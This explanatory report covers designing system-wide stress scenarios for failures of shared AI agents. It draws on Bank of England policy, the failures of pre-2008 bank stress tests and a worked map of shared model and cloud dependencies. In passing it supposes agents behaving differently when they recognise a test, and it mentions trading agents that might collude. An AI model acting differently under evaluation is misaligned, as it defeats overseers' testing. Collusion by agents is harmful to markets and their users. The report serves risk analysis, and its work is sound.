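# Designing system-wide stress scenarios for failures of widely deployed AI agents

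## What a system-wide stress test is, and why one is wanted for AI agents

A stress test estimates what a severe hypothetical shock would do to an organisation or a system. Financial regulators run such tests on banks by describing a shock, such as a deep recession, and calculating how much each bank would lose. A system-wide test applies one scenario to many kinds of organisation at once to study how their reactions affect each other. Since 2025 British lawmakers and central bankers have debated whether to run a system-wide test for AI agents. These are systems built on an AI model that take a series of actions towards a goal, such as placing orders or changing records, without a person approving each action.

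In a hypothetical case, sixty financial firms run their agents on the same model. The company that supplies the model is their provider, a term that also covers companies supplying the cloud computing or software on which many organisations' agents run. At ten on a Tuesday morning, the model stops responding. Payment firms' agents leave transfers half checked, fund managers' agents place no orders, and no one at the banks has taken over the customer disputes that agents were handling. These disruptions are the first-round effect, meaning the damage a shock does before anyone reacts to it.

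Customers who do not see their wages arrive then start moving money to other banks. The firms switch their agents to a back-up model, but forty of them chose the same one, so it becomes very slow. Traders notice that the usual buyers have stopped trading and stop offering prices themselves. The further damage caused by these reactions of firms, people and agents is called the second-round effect, and it can exceed the initial damage.

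A test of the model alone would miss almost all of the effects of a system-wide failure. It can measure how often the model makes mistakes on set tasks, or how easily an attacker misleads it, but the score would be the same whether one firm used the model or a thousand did. Somebody has to ask the firms how many of them depend on the model, what their staff would do in the first minutes after it failed, and whether the back-up could serve them all.

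In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, considered what would happen if autonomous systems came into wide use. Even if each system did what its owner intended, they could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

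Survey data give some basis for the shared dependence in the invented case. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the top three providers accounted for almost 75% of cloud computing, 45% of models and about 30% of data among the financial firms that the Bank and its fellow regulator surveyed in 2024. The share for models had almost doubled since 2022. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank, added that cloud, models and data tend to come as a package, so it is hard to separate a model from the cloud it runs on. The providers also serve other sectors, so a failure at one of them would affect those sectors at the same time. On a small scale, and without any agents involved, this happened in October 2025, when an outage at Amazon Web Services knocked Lloyds Banking Group and several other companies offline, as Bloomberg's reporters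 wrote in Claims Journal.

### The kinds of stress test

One exercise can have two of these names, because each name describes a different feature of a test. "Supervisory" and "exploratory" describe what the test is for, "system-wide" describes who takes part, "operational" describes what breaks, and "reverse" describes the direction of the reasoning.

| Kind | Who takes part | What it measures | What follows from the result |
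|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory | Individual firms, usually large banks | Losses, against a required level of capital | The regulator judges each firm and may act on it |
| Exploratory | Whichever firms can teach the authority something | How firms behave and where strain builds up | No pass or fail; the authority learns about weak points |
| System-wide | Many kinds of firm at once | The effect of firms' reactions on each other | Findings about the system, which no single firm could reach |
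| Operational | Firms that deliver an important service | Whether and how fast the service recovers | Repairs to back-ups and to joint plans for recovery |
| Reverse | One firm, or an authority | Which events could lead to a chosen disaster | A list of those events and of the weak points they share |

The Bank of England's 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test is an example of the supervisory kind. Capital is the money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) found that UK banks could continue to support the economy in conditions materially worse than expected. The Bank also publishes results for each bank, and its committees use them to decide what to do. Measuring capital is of limited use for a failure of AI agents, because a bank with ample capital may still be unable to send a payment.

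Operational tests come closer. Hall described to the Treasury Committee the Bank's cyber and operational stress test, which assumes that a service such as cloud computing has failed and examines how firms recover. Part of the test looks at each firm separately, including what it would switch to, whether that back-up is ready and whether it can handle the volume. Hall remarked that pen and paper could not. The other part brings the firms together, because each tends to choose what suits itself rather than what suits the system. In the invented case above, choosing the popular back-up model was sensible for each of the forty firms.

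The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario uses two of the names. It has no pass mark and includes many kinds of firm. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the deputy governor for financial stability, described this type of exercise as a simulation in several rounds that focuses on how financial market participants behave as they learn of each other's actions. Repeating the rounds reveals second-round effects, because a bank asked only once how it would respond to a shock will assume that no one else reacts.

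In a reverse stress test, the designers pick an outcome they could not accept, such as no wages reaching any account for two days, and work back to the events that could cause it. This suits AI agents rather well, because the people who run a payment system know what would count as a disaster, even though they have few past failures from which to estimate what is likely.

The natural choice for testing the failure of a shared model is therefore an exploratory, system-wide exercise that begins with an operational shock. A reverse test can help to find the shock.

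### Falling AI shares are a different shock

Press reports use "AI stress test" and "AI shock" for several things, two of which have little to do with agents failing. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) described an economic shock in which AI destroys jobs and businesses, households and companies default on their loans, and lenders take the losses. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) covered AI-related debt. The Bank estimates that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. If investors lost faith in AI, those bonds and the companies' shares would fall together.

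AI valuations could fall on a day when every agent in the country worked perfectly. The fall would reach banks as losses, through prices and loans, and a capital test can measure those losses in pounds. A failure of the agents themselves might barely move AI companies' shares. Its effects spread through actions that stop or go ahead wrongly, and the useful measures are hours without a service and the number of bad transactions to undo.

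A fall in AI valuations and a failure of AI agents can each trigger the other. A provider that could no longer borrow might switch its service off, and a spectacular failure of agents might frighten investors. But a scenario about agents begins when the service stops or the agents misbehave, whatever the cause, and a scenario about valuations need not include either event. The distinction also helps in reading the official record, because some of the Bank's response to calls for AI stress tests concerns valuations and jobs.

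### Calls and replies, 2025 to 2026

The FPC had taken up the subject before the lawmakers did. In April 2025 it named four areas to watch: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, operational problems at AI providers, and cyber attacks. It also endorsed using stress tests and scenario analysis to study them.

That October the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the finance ministry and the Bank, asked Hall whether anyone had made contingency plans for a market crash driven by AI. Hall replied that the Bank had run one system-wide test, without AI in it, and could run the same kind of test with an AI scenario as the risks evolved and "we are able to think of a scenario". The Bank already had the means to run the exercise, but it still had to devise an AI scenario, which is a larger task than it sounds.

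In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, to conduct AI-specific stress tests. They accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. Claims Journal reported that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, did not feel confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI incident. The MPs also asked HM Treasury, the finance ministry, to designate the big AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Designation would give financial regulators direct oversight of suppliers they do not otherwise regulate.

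The Bank's reply is dated 1 April, and the committee published it on 16 April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the charge of "wait and see" and described work in progress. Bank staff were analysing scenarios of how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core markets, partly so that the Bank's wider stress tests, including the system-wide ones, would cover the range of outcomes. They were also working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests, and developing simulations with foreign counterparts to find out when trading agents would "herd" (all buy or sell together).

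This partly meets the MPs' request. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable, but did not promise one devoted to AI. The economic scenarios are mostly about the other kind of shock. The operational tests and the simulations are relevant to agents, but neither tests banks, funds and payment firms together against the same agent failure. Breeden also pointed to two cyber scenarios that an industry taskforce had written for firms' own testing, in which the attackers use AI.

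Hillier responded more warmly to the Bank than to the Treasury. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the Bank was "grasping the nettle" to some extent, while the powers over critical third parties had not been used. Treasury minister Lucy Rigby told the committee to expect the first designations during 2026.

British financial rules are "technology-agnostic", meaning they set out what firms must achieve and let them choose the tools. The FCA's David Geale defended this approach to the MPs in October 2025, arguing that a named senior manager is always accountable for the result. In the June 2026 speech, Breeden conceded that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", that a person could not realistically supervise everything an agent does, and that more elaborate accountability rules might be necessary. Holding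 a manager accountable afterwards does not stop a thousand similar actions in the minute before the manager hears of them. A stress scenario is one of the few ways to learn in advance whether anyone could step in.

In the same speech, Breeden urged authorities to treat disruption at several firms at once as more likely than they had before, and to improve the tools for testing its impact in advance. One reason was that repairs, like attacks, can do damage, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, said that a provider that shut down a shared service as a precaution could disrupt many firms, as a successful attack would. According to UK Finance, the Bank is considering AI scenarios for its cyber and operational tests that emphasise simultaneous disruption and short response times.

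*Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in Claims Journal on 21 October, reported that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that nothing had been decided and another that there were options besides AI. The Bank's current exercise, its second, examines private markets, meaning lending and investment outside public exchanges. Its scenario includes the valuation shock already described, in which AI valuations fall and the technology's development stalls.

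Authorities outside Britain have been working on related problems. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7 countries asked their finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks of AI further, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted on sound practices for adopting it. Germany's central bank is a partner in the herding simulations. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI*, which draws on developments up to October 2026, covers shared dependencies, the authority that firms delegate to agents, and recovery that firms can trust. It is intended for research and discussion and imposes no requirements. All of this work is guidance or research. Some of it is useful to anyone writing a scenario, but it stops short of an exercise in which firms have to say what they would do.

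### How urgent it is

Hall told a hearing in October 2025 that AI already in use posed no systemic risk, and described the dangers under discussion as "hypothetical future worlds". Mutton told the same hearing that firms rated roughly 70% of their uses of AI as low-impact. When asked about valuations, Hall said they were the imminent risk and the use of AI was a long-term one.

Much of this was still true a year later. In November 2026, according to Business Quarter, the FPC judged that agents were still used only to a limited extent in systemically important financial functions. Breeden had observed in June that trading firms mostly kept autonomous AI to safer tasks such as research, and that shoppers' agents mainly recommended purchases while people made the payments. These facts could support a reasonable argument for focusing the Bank's next exercise on a different threat.

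The main argument for starting soon is the speed at which AI is advancing. The FPC said in April 2026 that the risks were likely to grow, potentially rapidly. In June, Breeden cited estimates that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. She added that advances in AI's cyber abilities that spring had surprised the Bank. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hall was also warning that trading agents might collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

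A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026 partly supports both sides. Of the firms that completed it in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The last figure is somewhat reassuring, but these are counts of firms, not measures of what the agents do or how much money passes through them. One large dealer in government bonds with highly autonomous agents would matter more than fifty small brokers. Restricted agents could also cause the failure in the invented case at the start, where the problem was that all the agents stopped.

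Limited use of AI agents is a good reason not to impose a supervisory test with a pass mark, but a much weaker reason to delay an exploratory test, which is meant to find out how a system would behave and does not need a present danger to justify it. Firms can also change a shared back-up more cheaply while few critical services depend on it. The private markets exercise is not due to conclude until 2027. If the Bank chooses AI for the next exercise, the results will come later still, and by then agents may have much more authority than the 2026 survey found.

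## Why stress tests before 2008 missed the crisis

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) ran many stress tests in the years before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, but hardly any found a serious weakness. The crisis began with defaults on American home loans and spread worldwide after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) wrote that they knew of no test of a whole banking system that had detected the danger as it grew. The exercises now under discussion for AI agents are based on these tests and could easily repeat their mistakes.

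### How the tests worked

Economists call a test of many banks together a macro stress test, and in the early 2000s most of them followed the same steps. The testers chose what to put under stress, usually the loans made by a country's banks. They described a shock, such as a deep recession or a steep fall in house prices. A statistical model of the economy, fitted to past data, converted the shock into a path for growth, unemployment and interest rates. A second model, also fitted to the past, converted that path into the share of borrowers who would stop repaying. The testers could then work out each bank's loss:

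loss = loans × share of loans that default × share of each bad loan that the bank cannot recover

Finally, they subtracted the loss from the bank's capital and compared the remainder with a required minimum. For example, suppose a bank has £100 billion of loans, £10 billion of capital and a minimum of £5 billion. If the models predict that 4% of its loans will default and the bank recovers half of each bad loan, it loses £2 billion, keeps £8 billion of capital and passes.

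This calculation covers only the economy's effect on the bank. But a bank that has lost £2 billion may cut its lending, firms that cannot borrow may close, and their workers may default on their own loans. Few models included any of these effects, and most assumed that banks would not change their business during the recession. Macro tests covered many banks at once but left out the reactions that a system-wide scenario is meant to study.

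### A check against 43 crises

In *Macro stress tests and crises* (2009), Alfaro and Drehmann examined 43 banking crises in 30 countries, the earliest from 1974, and asked what a simple stress test run shortly before each one would have shown.

The method assumes that banking crises result from a weakening economy. But only just over half of the crises in the sample followed a sharp drop in growth, unusually volatile growth or three years of low growth. In the four countries whose crises began in 2007, the economy kept growing at around 2.5% a year until about six months into the crisis.

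To judge the scenarios, Alfaro and Drehmann built a deliberately plain forecasting model for each crisis, using only data from before it:

growth this quarter = constant + b × growth last quarter + error

Some versions of the model also used growth from two quarters earlier. The error is the difference between forecast and actual growth. For each crisis, the study took the largest downward error in the country's record up to that point and fed it into the model a year before the crisis began. It then compared the resulting fall in growth with the actual fall.

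In 67% of the crises, the stress scenario was milder than the event. It was milder in all eleven crises that began in 2007 or 2008, even though several of those countries had been through a banking crisis before. The scenario was milder in 83% of crises where growth had averaged more than 2% over the previous three years, compared with 36% where growth had been slower.

Alfaro and Drehmann also checked whether the fitted relationship held through each crisis. They counted it as broken if growth departed from the model for four straight quarters by more than chance would explain. It broke in 28 of the 43 crises, including ten of the eleven most recent.

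A model with one variable is much cruder than anything a central bank would use, so these percentages are weak evidence about any particular official test. Alfaro and Drehmann doubted that a more complex model would do better, because a model with hundreds of equations has hundreds of relationships that can break down. A more serious problem is that the 67% combines two faults, opening shocks that were too small and simulations that left out the damage failing banks did to the economy. The real falls in growth include that damage, so some scenarios may have begun with a severe enough shock and fallen short only because they omitted its later effects. Starting with a bigger shock would not correct that omission.

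### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Frame, Gerardi and Willen showed in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that a stress test can fail even when the economic forecast behind it is exactly right. They studied a test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy American home loans from lenders or guarantee them. In mid-2008 the two companies owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of these loans.

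A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and required it to base their capital requirements on a stress test. OFHEO spent almost a decade building the test and brought it into force in 2002. Observers called it state of the art. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

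Each company had to hold enough capital to last through ten years of stress, plus an extra 30% to cover management and operational failings. Interest rates rose sharply in one version of the scenario and fell sharply in the other. House prices followed the path they had taken in one southern region of the United States between 1984 and 1993. A statistical model estimated how many borrowers would default, based on factors including the loan's age, its size relative to the price of the house, and the chance that the house was now worth less than the debt.

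Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. At the end of March 2008, with house prices well into their decline, the test still showed a comfortable surplus. On 6 September the government judged both companies insolvent and took control of them. The rescue eventually cost the US Treasury $187.5 billion.

Frame and colleagues reran OFHEO's default model on 30-year fixed-rate loans, which made up about three quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. They supplied the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so any error had to come from the model. For the end of 2007, the model predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years. The actual figure was about 2%, and it rose to 2.5% in 2008.

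OFHEO had fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it, although lenders had since changed whom they lent to and how much proof of income they asked for. In the older data, borrowers whose loan covered more than 90% of the house's price were about four times as likely to default as those whose loan covered less than 60%, but by the end of 2008 they were sixteen times as likely. Frame and colleagues found that refitting the model every quarter on the latest seven years of data would have cut the errors after 2006 by about half. If OFHEO had also added credit scores, paperwork and local unemployment to the model, it would have seen a capital shortage by mid-2007.

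The scenario was also too mild. Its house prices rose for the first ten quarters, then fell by 11% from peak to trough, against 18% in the real bust. With the true price path and the improved model, the shortage would have been visible at the end of 2006, but nobody knew that path then. Frame and colleagues point out that a scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it was worth, so they do not count the mild scenario as a flaw in the test.

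The failure to refit the model is harder to excuse, although the law made every change an administrative burden by requiring OFHEO to publish the whole model, down to the individual parameters. OFHEO had also decided to count only loans that the companies already held, so a test run in 2006 could not include the loans made in 2007 and 2008, which caused most of the damage.

### Iceland

Between 2003 and the crisis, Iceland's banking system grew from about 100% of the country's annual output to almost 1,000%. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Wagner, 2010), a background paper for the IMF's evaluation office, describes how the IMF monitored this growth. Investment banks and other outsiders had warned that the three largest banks raised almost all their money from investors in financial markets, who could refuse to renew it. In 2007 a member of the IMF's board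 said that Iceland was operating like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets.

An IMF team assessed Iceland's financial system in June 2008. Its report, dated 19 August, noted that the banks' figures were above the regulatory minimum and that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". It then listed many vulnerabilities but offered reassurance that the banks were dealing with them, partly by taking deposits from savers abroad. The report mentioned only in passing that these savers might withdraw their money quickly. A separate IMF report on the country's economy that month warned of severe financial strain if foreign funding stayed scarce.

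Iceland's financial regulator, the FME, ran a stress test on figures from the end of June 2008. It assumed simultaneous shocks to shares, bonds, loan quality and the Icelandic króna, and required each bank's capital to stay above 8% of its risk-weighted assets. The four largest banks all passed. The test lowered Glitnir's ratio from 11.2% to 10.8% and Landsbanki's from 10.3% to 9.4%, the pensions magazine IPE reported. On mid-2007 figures, the FME's test had lowered Glitnir's ratio by 0.7 percentage points and Landsbanki's by 2.5, so both banks looked less sensitive to shocks than they had a year earlier. In early October 2008, nearly nine-tenths of the banking system collapsed, according to the Central Bank of Iceland.

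The FME's stress tests measured losses, but a shortage of funding was the more pressing danger. None of the shocks it tested involved lenders refusing to lend to the banks. A bank can have a good capital ratio, which compares what it owns with what it owes, and still run out of cash, because it cannot pay a debt due today with a mortgage that its customer will repay over twenty years.

Iceland was an extreme case of a common pattern. A consultant's review of assessments in 31 countries, published in the IMF and World Bank's *The Financial Sector Assessment Program After Ten Years* (2009), found that all the assessments included stress tests, but that overall the tests gave no significant insight into the crisis. Iceland's assessment did discuss both liquidity and foreign funding, so simple neglect does not explain the failure there. But many of the assessment reports put something positive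 before each concern, and some left their main concerns out of the summary.

### Why so few people ran harsher tests

In his February 2009 speech *Why banks failed the stress test*, Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, looked for the causes in people's behaviour (Haldane, 2009). One cause was disaster myopia, the habit of treating a disaster as impossible once it is far enough in the past. Banks had fitted their risk models to the calm decade before 2007. In the longer British record, which starts in 1857 for most of the economic series, growth varied about four times as much as in that decade, unemployment five times and earnings twelve times. British regulators asked banks to simulate a one-in-25-year recession, which meant a 1.4% fall in output based on the 25 years up to 2007, but a 3.8% fall based on the full record.

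Another cause was that no bank could see the whole network of debts. To know how safe it was to lend to another bank, a lender needed to know who owed money to that bank, and who owed money to those debtors.

Haldane's third cause was incentives. He recalled that a few years before the crisis, officials from the Bank and the financial regulator of the time asked a group of banks why they tested only for very modest stresses. One banker answered that nobody had any reason to run a severe test and show it to management. If a shock that bad arrived, the people in charge would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs whatever they had done, and the state would have to rescue the bank anyway.

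This is one remark from one meeting, but governments did go on to rescue the banks. Haldane also reported that when officials more recently asked banks to run a scenario resembling the recession then under way, some replied that it would take months, because they ran such tests only once a year to satisfy the rules. Tests that took months to run could not have guided those banks' week-to-week decisions.

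### The American tests of 2009

That same February, the US Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, announced a stress test of the country's 19 largest banking groups. This test is the best evidence that stress tests can be useful. Frame and colleagues report that people widely saw it as credible and thought it had reduced uncertainty about the banks. The Federal Reserve later made such tests annual.

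Borio and colleagues argued that macro stress tests are poor at early warning but much better at managing a crisis that has already begun, which would explain why a method that failed so badly in 2007 could succeed two years later. Before a crisis, profits and asset prices look best just when banks have taken the most risk, so a test starts from figures that make the banks look safer than they are. A fragile system can break under an ordinary shock, but the models of the time showed damage only under an enormous shock, which people dismiss as implausible. Before August 2007, for example, the rate banks paid to borrow from each other was 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points above a nearly riskless rate. During the crisis the gap rose above 3 points. Borio and colleagues doubted that anyone would have taken a scenario with such a large gap seriously.

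By 2009 the weak spots were visible and banks were already losing money, so it was easier to choose a relevant scenario and get people to accept it. Alfaro and Drehmann's results fit this account, since their historical scenarios were severe enough in 64% of the cases where growth had already been weak.

The American authorities also had Treasury money ready for any bank that fell short and could not raise capital from investors. Frame and colleagues call this support critical to the test's success. Without such a promise, Borio and colleagues argued, people would suspect the authorities of making the test too easy to avoid the cost of rescuing banks. The officials also drew on several independent estimates of losses and revenue, which made the results easier to believe.

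It is hard to say how much of the calm came from the test, because the money came with it. Two of the three assessments that Frame and colleagues cite are by Ben Bernanke and Daniel Tarullo, both senior Federal Reserve officials at the time. Still, the test worked well enough to show that a test's purpose and timing matter as much as its technique.

An exercise on AI agents in the next few years would probably take place before any large failure, and the older tests did worst under those conditions. Borio and colleagues did see some benefits to testing even in quiet times. A test brings together specialists who rarely talk to each other and exposes gaps in the data. Adding up the banks' answers can also reveal contradictions, as when several banks all expect to gain market share after the same shock. In the invented case of the sixty firms, adding up the answers would have shown that forty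 of them relied on one back-up model.

### The same faults in a test of AI agents

The easiest mistake to repeat is making the scenario too mild. A designer might take the longest outage that a large provider has had and add a few hours, much as earlier testers started from the worst recession in their data. The IMF and World Bank review gave two more reasons for mild shocks: authorities feared that a severe scenario would start a run on the banks, and assessors struggled to imagine anything worse. Designers of AI agent scenarios face the same difficulty imagining severe events, but the fear of a run mostly doesn't apply, since a hypothetical outage gives savers little reason to withdraw their money. Haldane could look back to 1857 for worse recessions, but AI agents have only a few years of history, so designers have to find another basis for severity.

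An authority that asked each firm how long its agents would be down and then averaged the answers would miss feedback. To capture feedback, Haldane proposed running tests in several rounds, as the Bank's exploratory scenarios now do. Borio and colleagues were sceptical, because they thought firms had reasons to misreport how they would react and nobody could build a reliable calculation on the replies. They also thought losses from assets that many banks held did more harm than chains of debt between banks, which is a good argument for looking first at shared models and clouds. Their doubts about replies apply as much to a bank's staff now as they did then, but less to its agents, because a tester can give an agent the situation and watch what it does. Agents may also react within seconds, whereas a banking crisis left the authorities days or weeks to step in.

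Before the crisis, banks held new securities made from bundles of loans. No crisis data existed for these securities, so testers commonly assumed that they would behave like company bonds with the same credit rating. Borio and colleagues reconstructed such a test with default rates from the Great Depression and price falls three times as bad as the worst year since 1990. The real losses were still larger for every rating except the very highest. A tester of AI agents would make the same mistake by assuming that an agent fails like the software it replaced. Ordinary software often stops and shows an error message, while an agent may carry on and make a thousand wrong payments. Relying on error rates from normal days would repeat the earlier testers' reliance on calm years, because agents that share a model may all go wrong on the same unusual day. Nobody could rerun the mortgage market of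 2006 under stress, but a tester can put an agent through an invented crisis, which is useful as long as the agent does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

Stale assumptions would probably do more harm with agents than they did with mortgages. OFHEO's model went out of date over several years, but a list of which firms use which AI model could be wrong within months, and a provider may update the model between the test and the publication of the results. The list would also omit agents that firms introduce after the survey, as OFHEO's test omitted the loans of 2007. A wrong list can hide large losses, as happened at the Swiss bank UBS. Its internal models treated the holdings that later caused most of its losses as fully hedged and counted them as zero. According to Borio and colleagues, even a test that used the actual crisis as its scenario would have found nothing. A firm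 that does not know that its customer-service supplier relies on the failed model would also report zero exposure. An exploratory exercise need not have OFHEO's legal difficulty, however, and its organisers could correct the list every time they ran it.

AI agents create incentives similar to those Haldane's banker described. The people best placed to design a severe test inside a firm are often the ones who introduced the agents, and a bad result could delay their project. Providers also have little incentive to tell customers how badly their agents could fail. The banker's expectation of a government rescue is less applicable here, because there is no established practice of rescuing firms from software failures and a government cannot restart a broken model with money. A manager might still prefer the same provider as everyone else, expecting a regulator to be gentler with sixty firms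 that fail together than with one that fails alone.

All these faults contribute to the last one, false comfort. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office listed stress test results among the sources of complacency before the crisis. With AI agents, a firm may take a good result as a reason to give its agents more authority, which makes the result out of date. The Bank's exploratory scenarios have no pass mark, which removes the most quotable kind of reassurance, so the comparison with the FME's 8% threshold is weak in that respect. But the IMF did not give Iceland a pass mark either, and its report still included one reassuring sentence alongside the dangers it listed.

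## Choosing what to protect and mapping shared dependencies

It is safer for a scenario designer to start with a service that people would miss, decide how long they could manage without it, and then trace the agents and suppliers behind it. A designer who starts with the agents may count them without knowing which ones matter. Iceland's regulator made a similar mistake when it measured its banks' capital as they were about to run out of cash.

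The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) sorts vital financial services into three groups: payments and settlement, deposits and lending, and insurance together with the activities that keep markets running. The strongest candidates for a scenario are services that customers cannot replace and whose loss does harm quickly. In November 2023 attackers crippled ICBC Financial Services, an American broker that clears trades in US government debt. That market suffered only some disruption because traders had several other ways to trade. British shoppers have fewer alternatives if card payments stop. Cash fell from just over 60% of payments in 2007 to 14% in 2022, according to a 2023 speech by Elisabeth Stheeman, then an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee.

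### How the FPC set a limit for payments

An impact tolerance is the most disruption to a service that an authority judges bearable, usually stated as a length of time. While preparing its first cyber stress test, the FPC decided to set the limit at the point where disruption would start to cause material economic harm, as the accountancy firm PwC's *FPC reveals operational resilience stress test details* (2019) explained. The committee chose the end of the "value date", the day on which a payment is due, as the deadline. For example, wages due on Friday must arrive by the end of Friday, even if computer systems fail that morning.

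This deadline is based on what the customer needs, and it makes the time of the failure matter. A bank has most of the day to find another way to pay if its model stops at nine in the morning, but very little time if it stops at four in the afternoon. The deadline applies only to critical payments, but it covers every kind of operational disruption.

A stress test in 2022 led the FPC to revise the limit. In the scenario, as Stheeman described it, an attacker with help from an insider altered payees' details at two firms at once, so that payments would go to the wrong accounts. The firms had to report whether they could still make critical payments on the due date. The FPC kept the deadline, but accepted that a firm with corrupted data might do more harm by rushing to meet it than by missing it. Such a firm could soften the effects through other measures, such as emergency cash or larger overdrafts.

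That exception is especially relevant to agents. A faulty agent may have been sending wrong payments all morning, and a bank that restarts its systems before finding them could meet the deadline while spreading the errors. A scenario about agents therefore needs a second limit besides time, perhaps the number of wrong transactions that staff could find and reverse in a day.

Firms must also know how to apply the limit. In the Bank's next cyber test, providers and users of wholesale financial services modelled a suspected attack on settlement. They had mature methods for modelling the scenario but did not fully understand the FPC's tolerance, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*. The end-of-day deadline was about five years old by then, so a designer should probably explain the tolerance before asking anyone to test against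 it.

In 2024, payments were the only service for which the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) had set a tolerance, and it was considering whether to set others. The Bank's current operational test, launched in April 2026, examines disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page, these tests will now go beyond payments and settlement, and the findings of the current one are due in summer 2027.

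### Hospital admissions and software updates

The delay a hospital can tolerate varies by patient, so hospitals have no single deadline like a payment's value date. If agents that assign beds failed at several hospitals in one region, an emergency patient might come to harm within the hour, while someone waiting for a planned operation could often wait a few days. A single limit would be too loose for the first patient or needlessly strict for the second, so the hospitals would need at least two limits, which doctors would have to set. The hospitals could also soften a failure by sending ambulances to a neighbouring hospital, much as banks can hand out emergency cash. But that only works if the neighbour's agents are still running, and nobody can predict that without knowing what those agents depend on.

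The loss of software updates is less noticeable at first. An organisation that cannot install them may run normally for days, until an attacker uses a flaw that the missing update would have fixed. In its July 2026 stability report, the Bank of England warned that advanced AI models speed up the discovery of such flaws, so firms must fix them faster and more often. A reasonable tolerance for an urgent fix, such as 48 hours, might therefore become too long within a year.

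### Drawing the map

The designer's second task is to record what each organisation's agents depend on. Every agent runs on a particular version of a base model, which is a general-purpose AI model. The model runs in a cloud region, a group of data centres in one area. Agent software passes the model's decisions to tools, such as a payment system or a bed register, and data feeds supply prices or patient records. An identity system checks that the agent has permission to log in. A failure in any one of these can stop an agent, and if several organisations share the failed component, it can stop all of their agents at once.

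The table shows part of a map for five invented organisations. A full one would add columns for tools, data feeds and agent software.

| Organisation | Agent supplier | Base model and version | Cloud region | Identity system | Back-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | Own staff | Model 1, spring | London | K | Model 2 |
| Bank B | Vendor P | Model 1, spring | Dublin | K | Model 2 |
| Payment firm C | Vendor Q | Model 1, summer | London | L | Model 2 |
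| Insurer D | Vendor R | Model 2, spring | London | K | Model 1 |
| Hospital E | Vendor Q | Model 1, summer | Dublin | K | Staff |

Each column shows how many organisations a single failure would reach. Four of the five organisations depend on Model 1, because vendors P and Q both resell it. This isn't visible in the supplier column, which lists four sources of agents, none serving more than two organisations. Bank B may not know that it depends on Model 1, because its contract is with P.

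A fault in the summer release of Model 1 would affect only the payment firm and the hospital, while a complete shutdown of the model would also affect both banks. The banks and the payment firm would then all switch to Model 2, which already serves the insurer. *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that this kind of back-up may lack the capacity to serve everyone at the same time. If identity system K failed, both banks, the insurer and the hospital would lose their agents, and a second model would not help because the agents could not log in.

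To compare columns, a designer can start with the largest share, which is 40% for suppliers and 80% for models. Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each share and adds up the results:

suppliers: 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.28

models: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The index is the chance that two organisations picked at random rely on the same component, where the same organisation can be picked twice. It reaches 1 when every organisation relies on the same component. A map that stopped at the suppliers would have understated concentration by more than half.

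Official surveys tend to give the combined share of the top three providers, which is less useful for a scenario than the share of the largest one. If three providers have 79% of a market between them, each might have about 26%, or one might have 77% and the others 1% each. The worst failure of a single provider would affect about a quarter of the market in the first case and about three quarters in the second.

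All of these measures weight organisations equally. If payment firm C handles most of the region's payments, a scenario about payments should give it more weight. In a scenario about emergency admissions, the hospital's row might be the only one that matters.

EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports European Central Bank research which found that firms can share a risk from one AI technology even when each uses it differently. The map should therefore include every use of a component, even those that seem unrelated to the chosen service. It will still miss one kind of link, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

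### What sharing does to the odds

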